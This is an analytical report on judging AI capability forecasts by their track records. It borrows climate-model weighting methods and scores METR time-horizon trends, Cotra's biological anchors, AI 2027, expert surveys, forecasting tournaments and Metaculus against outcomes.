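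The IPCC did not treat all the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. Its scientists adjusted the CMIP6 projections using three published methods. They then averaged the adjusted ranges with those from a much simpler climate model set up to match the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity, as the notes to the IPCC's *Figure 4.11* explain. That assessment also drew on evidence from ancient climates, measurements of ocean heat and models of individual physical processes, according to *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022). The IPCC could therefore check the hot models against evidence that did not depend on their record of simulating recent temperatures.

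The IPCC still used the hot models for maps of what the world would look like at 1.5, 2 or 4 °C of warming, as RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out. A model that reaches 2 °C too early may still give a good picture of rainfall in a world that is 2 °C warmer. A model's weight can therefore depend on the question as well as its record.

The IPCC's adjusted projections covered global temperature, but researchers who study local impacts also need projections of daily extremes and rainfall, as Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains. In *Climate simulations*, Hausfather and colleagues (2022) urged these researchers to follow the IPCC in no longer treating all models equally, and suggested keeping only models whose warming response falls within a plausible range. This reproduces the IPCC's temperature projections while retaining most of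 the models.

### Does AI forecasting have the same ingredients?

Climate models are all based on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that will still hold in a warmer world. This gives scientists a reason to expect some of the models' skill to last. AI forecasting has no agreed equations that connect research and computing power to capabilities. Trend extrapolation relies on patterns in data that could stop holding. Compute anchor models come closest to describing a mechanism, but the reference points in Cotra's model give vastly different estimates of how much computation advanced AI needs. Surveys and forecasting platforms don't specify a mechanism.

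Climate models are also easier to weight because they all produce the same outputs, such as monthly temperatures for each part of the globe. AI frameworks produce dates, trend lines or probabilities, often for different definitions of advanced AI. Questions with deadlines, such as what METR's time horizon will be at the end of next year, could give them a common variable for short-range forecasts. Such questions could not do this for AGI, which has no measured value today to compare with the frameworks' outputs.

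Records on different questions may still be useful. Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2013), in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions*, argue that scientists can judge a prediction's credibility by past performance on problems that may differ from the one at hand. For instance, an AI framework that does badly on one-year questions probably deserves little trust on harder 20-year ones, but doing well on the one-year questions is much weaker evidence that it deserves a lot of trust on the 20-year ones.

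Climate scientists also have many more observations to test their models against. Brunner and colleagues could compare every model with 35 years of temperature and pressure data from around the globe. AI researchers have plenty of benchmark results, but few that several frameworks forecast in advance. Climate scientists can also run a new model through past decades and give it a record immediately. AI forecasters could do this with a trend or a compute model, although they would have to avoid using what they now know about the outcome. They can't do it with a survey, because the respondents already know what happened.

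There are also far fewer AI frameworks than the 20 or more models that ClimWIP normally needs. Counting individual forecasts instead of the four families would give a longer list, but many entries would overlap because they share data or draw on one another. AI forecasting needs a correction for similarity at least as much as climate science does, but has much less data to estimate it from.

Finally, climate scientists can test their weights on dozens of simulated futures, each with a matching simulated past. The nearest counterpart in AI is the trajectories produced by models such as the AI Futures Project's. Forecasters could treat each trajectory as the truth and test weights against it, but trajectories from one model share its assumptions. Surveys and forecasting platforms give probabilities for future events without simulating the years before them, so they provide no simulated past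 from which to calculate weights.

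## What record do trend extrapolation and compute anchor models have?

Forecasters have had less than two years to test METR's time horizon trend, and about six to test the inputs of Cotra's biological anchors model. Time horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend predicted, and algorithms have improved faster than Cotra's model assumed. *AI 2027*, a scenario based partly on trend extrapolation, forecast too much progress, at least until recently.

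### The time horizon trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the time horizon and estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

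Anyone extending the trend therefore had to choose a rate. The table projects both rates forward from 50 minutes in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compares the projections with METR's estimates for three later record-setting models.

| Model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
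| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.6 hours | 6.1 hours | about 12 hours |

The seven-month rate was too slow every time, and by February 2026 METR's estimate was more than four times the extrapolated value. The four-month rate was close for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 but gave half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the four-month rate could still have been right. METR had also switched to a larger set of tasks by then, which makes the last row less comparable with the others.

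The three rows are not independent checks, because the horizon of Opus 4.6 includes all the growth that had already put Opus 4.5 above the slower trend. One burst of fast progress in 2025 would therefore affect every later row. The table amounts to roughly one failed check of the seven-month rate and one or two successful checks of the four-month rate. The successful checks should count for less, because METR had offered the four-month rate only as a possibility, based on about a year of data.

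In 2025, extrapolating the trend worked better than accepting a plausible argument that progress would speed up. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast that year, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. This might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, with no very large jumps. But Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months after GPT-5, so a forecaster who believed those arguments would have been wrong about the date by less than a year.

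For the end of 2026, the two rates imply horizons of about 7 and 38 hours. Opus 4.6 passed the lower figure in February. Nobody can properly check the higher one because it is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. METR also hasn't published horizons for some leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

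The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) made one indirect estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to work out what METR would probably have measured. This gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models on 1 September 2026. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio still applied, the 50% horizon in September would have been nearly 150 hours, far above both trend lines. This figure is very rough because it extrapolates the relationship between the index and the time horizon to task lengths that nobody has measured reliably.

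### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest reported 50% time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the historical trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

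Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours with more than ten months of the year left. Cotra didn't take that number literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a human. Cotra found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

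The original forecast may still get a good score. It predicted the longest horizon METR would report by 31 December, and METR's tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably, so the reported figure could be close to 24 hours even if the best models can do much longer tasks. A scorer who followed the wording would then give a high mark to a forecast that its author had abandoned in March.

Cotra also forecast the top ECI score. It was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169. In August, the AI Futures Project used 161 as the current value in its model, slightly below the 163 that a straight line would give. That was a model input, not a published top score, but it suggests that the ECI trend was roughly holding while the time horizon was well above its trend. The record of trend extrapolation therefore depends on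 which measure a forecaster extrapolates.

Some of Cotra's forecasts relied on judgement instead of a trend. Cotra listed five things that AI would still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and gave each forecast a probability of about 80%. One was writing, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. This forecast was almost certainly wrong, because AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. But someone who makes five forecasts at 80% should expect to get one wrong, so a single miss is little evidence about Cotra's calibration.

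In December 2024, Cotra forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025 and overestimated progress on nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after the forecast. Cotra underestimated the combined annualised revenue of leading AI companies, forecasting about $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that error may come from the starting figure of $4.5 billion, which Cotra suspected was too low. Weighting forecasters by their 2025 benchmark results would have reduced Cotra's weight for optimism just before a year in which Cotra's forecasts were too cautious.

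### Errors in the measurements

A forecast can also look wrong because the outcome is hard to measure. METR estimates the length of most tasks from the average time of the people who completed them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

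If METR has overestimated the length of every task by the same proportion, the error cancels out when scoring forecasts of growth, because the starting point and the outcome are both too high. It doesn't cancel when a forecaster assumes that some fixed horizon, such as one month, is enough to automate a job. ErnestScribbler also pointed out that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a bias that the available data couldn't test.

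Another reason for caution about the doubling time is that METR's method assumes tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by statistician William Fithian (2026), reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

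The best models had passed the easy stretch by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes. Growth then sped up, even though a forecaster who knew about the easy stretch might reasonably have expected it to slow. The recent acceleration is therefore harder to explain as a quirk of the scale, although the estimates for the newest models are the noisiest.

### The inputs to biological anchors

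Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model uses three projected inputs that people can compare with data. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given capability every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years.

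Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress was the clearest miss. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 4-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 180-fold. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra's assumption concerned transformative AI, and algorithms may improve faster on a task that researchers can already measure.

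Cotra's other two inputs were more accurate. Her assumption about hardware prices was close to Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so Cotra's figure for 2025 was the right order of magnitude but probably a little early.

This makes three checks at most, and none tests the model's most distinctive claim, that brains and evolution show how much computation advanced AI will need. Those reference points differ by many orders of magnitude, so a model could forecast prices, spending and algorithms perfectly and still be decades out because it relied on the wrong one. Cotra could also have been right about the reference points and still have predicted too late a date because algorithms improved faster than assumed.

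Cotra's personal median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 in 2022. Cotra's January 2026 forecasts included a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research and development by the end of that year. The 2020 model had given transformative AI only an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. These are different milestones, but Cotra clearly now expected faster progress than the 2020 model had assumed.

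### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence. The scenario draws on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback, and it contains enough numbers for the AI Futures Project to grade it later.

For each prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means progress was on pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the leading company's valuation rises from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, about six months after publication. On a simple count of months, that is about a third of the predicted pace.

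In February 2026, the forecasters put overall progress on their quantitative predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. AI's effect on the speed of software research was also behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial effect. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion.

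The overall grade depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. They averaged within categories first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got results between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category was sensible because they were mainly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power would achieve. The grouping also shows that 15 predictions can amount to only a few separate checks.

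In August, the group regraded the scenario and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the change may reflect which predictions they counted. They removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing power predictions for late 2025. They also skipped a prediction about the computing power of China's leading AI company because they had too little data. The largest remaining miss was on how many people name AI as an important public issue. Dropping that prediction would have raised the grade again, and someone in the discussion that followed suggested that perhaps it should not have counted, because public opinion had no bearing on how fast AI advances.

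A forecaster estimating the current pace of AI progress has good reason to retire old predictions, because this summer's results matter more than last summer's. But someone calculating a performance weight needs to keep every prediction in the record, especially the bad ones.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, if METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic was right. Nine months earlier, they had assessed progress as clearly behind the scenario. The November comparison covered one important measure, not the full set of predictions.

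A pace multiplier also can't replace a Brier or log score, because *AI 2027* describes one sequence of events without giving a probability for each. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Progress at 80% of the scenario's pace could therefore have been close to what some of them expected.

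### The timelines model behind the scenario

The scenario came with a timelines model, which readers began to check within months. One of its graphs showed the 80% time horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, a reader pointed out that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. The reader considered this strong evidence against the timelines model's assumption that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, and doubted that any AI model would have a horizon eight times as long by the end of the year.

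The criticism was fair as a reading of the graph, but Lifland and Kokotajlo later explained that the graph contained an error. The 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the same model that matched the scenario's dates. The model therefore looks either much too fast or almost exactly right, depending on which curve is used. A strict scorer would use the graph because it is what the public saw, but the corrected run is a better test of whether the model's assumptions were sound.

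Lifland also compared the model with his own judgement. The model's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was December 2028. Lifland had chosen a median of 2030 to allow for unknown problems with the model, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But neither date had arrived, so he was judging two old forecasts by a newer one. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues expected AI to become able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. If they are right, December 2028 was the better forecast.

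In November, Naam questioned what the time horizon measures. Companies had begun to publish data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam's comparison implies that the 80% horizon on real research work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with the 26.7 hours he inferred for METR's tasks. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest.

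METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messier ones, so some gap was to be expected. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is a serious problem for models that treat the time horizon as a guide to automation. However, the internal figures come from two companies over a few months, and staff may give AI some impossible tasks. Naam also acknowledged that Anthropic may have been well ahead of the other two, which would help explain why METR found rapid acceleration there. His data are weaker evidence against forecasts of METR's own measurements, which are what the trend predicts.

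### Whose record is it?

Before turning any of this into a performance weight, someone has to decide what the weight belongs to. The AI Futures Project revises its model every few months, and each forecaster chooses their own inputs. These were their median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
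| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change to METR's new set of tasks, results for new models, and revised inputs. Both forecasters had cut their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. In August, they added the new methods based on coding uplift and revenue. The model kept the same name over the year, although its data, equations and settings all changed.

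Different versions of a model can disagree even when they describe the same scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked what 80% time horizon two versions implied for the end of 2026 if AI progressed at the speed of *AI 2027*. The original model gave about three working weeks. A run of the newer model, which they had adjusted by hand to match the scenario, gave about a year.

The strictest solution is to freeze each version, along with its inputs, and score only the forecasts it made, so that nobody can improve its record by fixing mistakes afterward. But each version then collects very few results before its authors replace it. The August version lasted less than three months, and its best-documented result is one large surprise, the acceleration at Anthropic. Its successor starts with no record, although it shares most of the August version's structure and probably some of its faults.

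Scoring authors rather than methods gives longer records. Cotra has forecasts from 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and Lifland has both model results and his own adjustments to them. This may be the most useful record for a reader deciding whose judgement to trust, but it can't show which method made a forecast accurate. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was a trend extrapolation with an upward adjustment, and the adjustment improved it. An author's circumstances also change. By March 2026, Cotra was working at METR, the organisation whose measurements would determine whether the forecast was right.

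Pooling results by family gives the most data and most closely matches the choice between trends, compute models, surveys and platforms. But it also makes it easy to choose which forecast represents a family after seeing the results. Trend extrapolation looks poor if judged by the seven-month rate and good if judged by the four-month rate. A family also contains forecasts with little in common. For example, the failure of Cotra's algorithmic assumption is weak evidence about the AI Futures Project's model, which uses different estimates.

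A workable compromise is to score the forecasts each forecaster had published as of fixed dates. On the first day of every quarter, for example, a scorer could record each forecaster's probability for the same question about the following year, whichever version of the model produced it. This would measure both how good each version is and how well the forecaster revises the model. The time between forecast and deadline would have to be the same for everyone, since a forecaster who updates in November has a large advantage over one who last updated in January. The AI Futures Project keeps dated copies of each forecaster's settings online, which makes this kind of scoring possible. For methods without such an archive, scorers would have to start collecting forecasts now.

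## What record do expert surveys, forecasting panels and markets have?

People were forecasting AI progress long before METR measured time horizons, and researchers have scored some of these forecasts. Experts, superforecasters and platform users have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. They have erred in both directions on revenue, public concern and computing power.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

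Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

The institute highlighted four results on AI. Three were the scores that language models reached on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

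| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. But this may partly be because they tend to expect fast progress, and AI did progress fast. In climate technology, the experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made them less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

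Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Performance weights based on all 38 questions would therefore be nearly equal, while weights based on the four AI results would strongly favour the experts. The AI results are more relevant, but there are only four, and better language models contributed to all of them.

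Combining forecasts made much more difference than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts, more than five times the gap between the groups. (A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants did have some skill.)

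The institute also tested two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

This is a rare direct comparison of human judgement with trend extrapolation, but it provides little evidence about AI in particular. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores were rising quickly, so the no-change rule must have done badly on questions about them.

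The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Scores from the first 38 questions don't help much in choosing between such views, because forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks.

In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. They greatly underestimated progress, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Weights based on these contests would favour skilled forecasters over AI experts, the opposite of weights based on the tournament's AI results.

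### A survey about 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They expected much faster progress than AI researchers in general, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

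These are their median forecasts for the best benchmark scores by the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
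| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, but it wrote this before the OSWorld result of 66.3% was corrected. With the corrected figure, the median forecast was more than 12 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts.

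The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because the forecast pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. The best score jumped while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced a model called o3. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, with an average of 81%. On revenue, only 58% did. These respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmark scores well but were overconfident about revenue.

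The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that $6.4 billion would have been a better figure for the end of that year. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

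Respondents, by contrast, overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas:

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
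| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and the outcomes depended on one company's assessments of its own models.

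The survey offers little basis for weighting respondents by how soon they expect advanced AI. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

People can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but advanced AI to take decades, because they think high scores will not translate into useful work. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggested that, because respondents' forecasts were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for 2030, their median date. But the respondents who expected it later forecast the benchmarks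 just as well, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

Some prominent forecasters did well. Cotra came third, and three members of the AI Futures Project who agreed to share their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Lifland kept his own rank private because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. A high rank does not mean the forecasts were accurate. Cotra made large errors, especially on revenue, but most other people did worse overall.

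### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that could eventually provide a much better record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the general public. Panellists answer many questions with fixed dates and explain their reasoning. Because many of the same people return, researchers can compare their forecasts on one topic with their views on another.

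In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's organisers said they looked forward to identifying its most accurate members and seeing what those members believe about other topics. That would be a first step towards performance weighting. The panel only began in the summer of 2025, and the institute does not appear to have published overall accuracy scores for it yet. But two of the panel's forecasts for 2026 already look too low.

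In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast.

The forecast was too low, but by less than these percentages suggest. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. Two additional problems are weak evidence that the experts had misjudged AI progress by five years.

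The second forecast was about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median with more than seven months of the year left.

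The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, the long-run rate METR published in 2025. At the faster rate of doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts may not have calculated it this way, but their forecast was in effect an extension of the slower trend, after a year in which that trend had repeatedly been too slow.

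METR published new measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, dividing 40 hours by 5.5, the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. Extending May's measurement at the new doubling rate gives about 11 hours by late November.

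Both estimates are rough, but each is at least twice the panel's medians for the end of 2026. They also suggest that AI is near or past an 80% horizon of eight hours, which the median superforecaster expected in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. On this question, the superforecasters were slightly less wrong than the experts, unlike in the 2022 tournament.

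Some of the panel's other questions will be harder to score. One asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected (discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). A scorer would have to compare the 23% with the panel's vote in 2030 rather than with a yes-or-no outcome.

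### Surveys of AI researchers

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for decades. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these predictions and found that those by experts looked much like those by non-experts. Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The study is now mostly of historical interest because it covers individual statements from before modern AI, many of them without probabilities.

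AI Impacts has the best-known series of surveys. Its 2016 survey gave a median date of about 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2022 survey gave almost the same date, 2060, but a year later the median had fallen to 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for full automation of labour moved even more that year, from 2164 to 2116.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but the shifts show how unstable the forecasts are. The median moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A shift this large in one year should have been unlikely if the 2022 respondents had properly allowed for the chance of such news. The two surveys did not question exactly the same people, which could explain part of the change.

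Question wording has effects of a similar size. Sarma and colleagues report that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years. Anyone giving "expert surveys" a performance weight would therefore have to specify which version of the question it applied to.

The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, some of which AI has now reached. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in mid-2022, researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily Googleable questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT came out within months. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to write high-school essays in about 2026, which was also too late, by a few years.

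Other forecasts from 2016 were too early. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by the early 2020s, but robots could not do so by then. Examples such as the history essay are easy to remember because AI reached them suddenly, so a fair score would need to include every milestone and the probabilities that respondents gave for particular years. There seems to be no such score for the whole series. Producing one would be difficult because people can disagree about whether a system writes or answers questions well enough to count.

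In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large survey on when human-level AI might arrive. Researchers have since answered narrower questions, including in a December 2024 survey whose forecast for famous mathematics problems now looks decades too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is smaller, but it is surveyed more often and gets more questions with near deadlines, which are more useful for weighting than another median date in the 2040s.

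### Forecasting platforms and markets

Metaculus has the largest scored record on AI questions, although the available analyses date from 2023. Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred (2023), who worked for Metaculus, scored two ways of combining users' forecasts on 152 resolved AI questions. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good past scores, then makes the result more extreme to correct for excessive caution.

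| Type of question | Score used (lower is better) | Uninformed guess | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions | Brier | 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| 88 numerical questions | Continuous ranked probability | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.103 |

Both methods clearly beat an uninformed guess, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions and an even spread over the possible range for numerical ones. A Brier score of 0.207 is not far below the 0.25 that a 50% guess earns, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on average score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability was between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The score is therefore consistent with excellent forecasts of hard questions, but it doesn't prove that the forecasts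 were excellent.

The comparison between the two predictions is the closest thing here to a test of performance weighting on AI questions. The performance-weighted version scored 12% better on yes-or-no questions and 7% worse on numerical ones. The result is hard to interpret because Metaculus both weighted users by their record and made the forecasts more extreme. Peter Mühlbacher explained that some of the worst forecasts on numerical questions were already overconfident, and making them more extreme added to the problem. Without that adjustment, weighting users by their record might have helped on numerical questions too. Metaculus also weighted individuals, who can each answer hundreds of questions, rather than whole forecasting frameworks.

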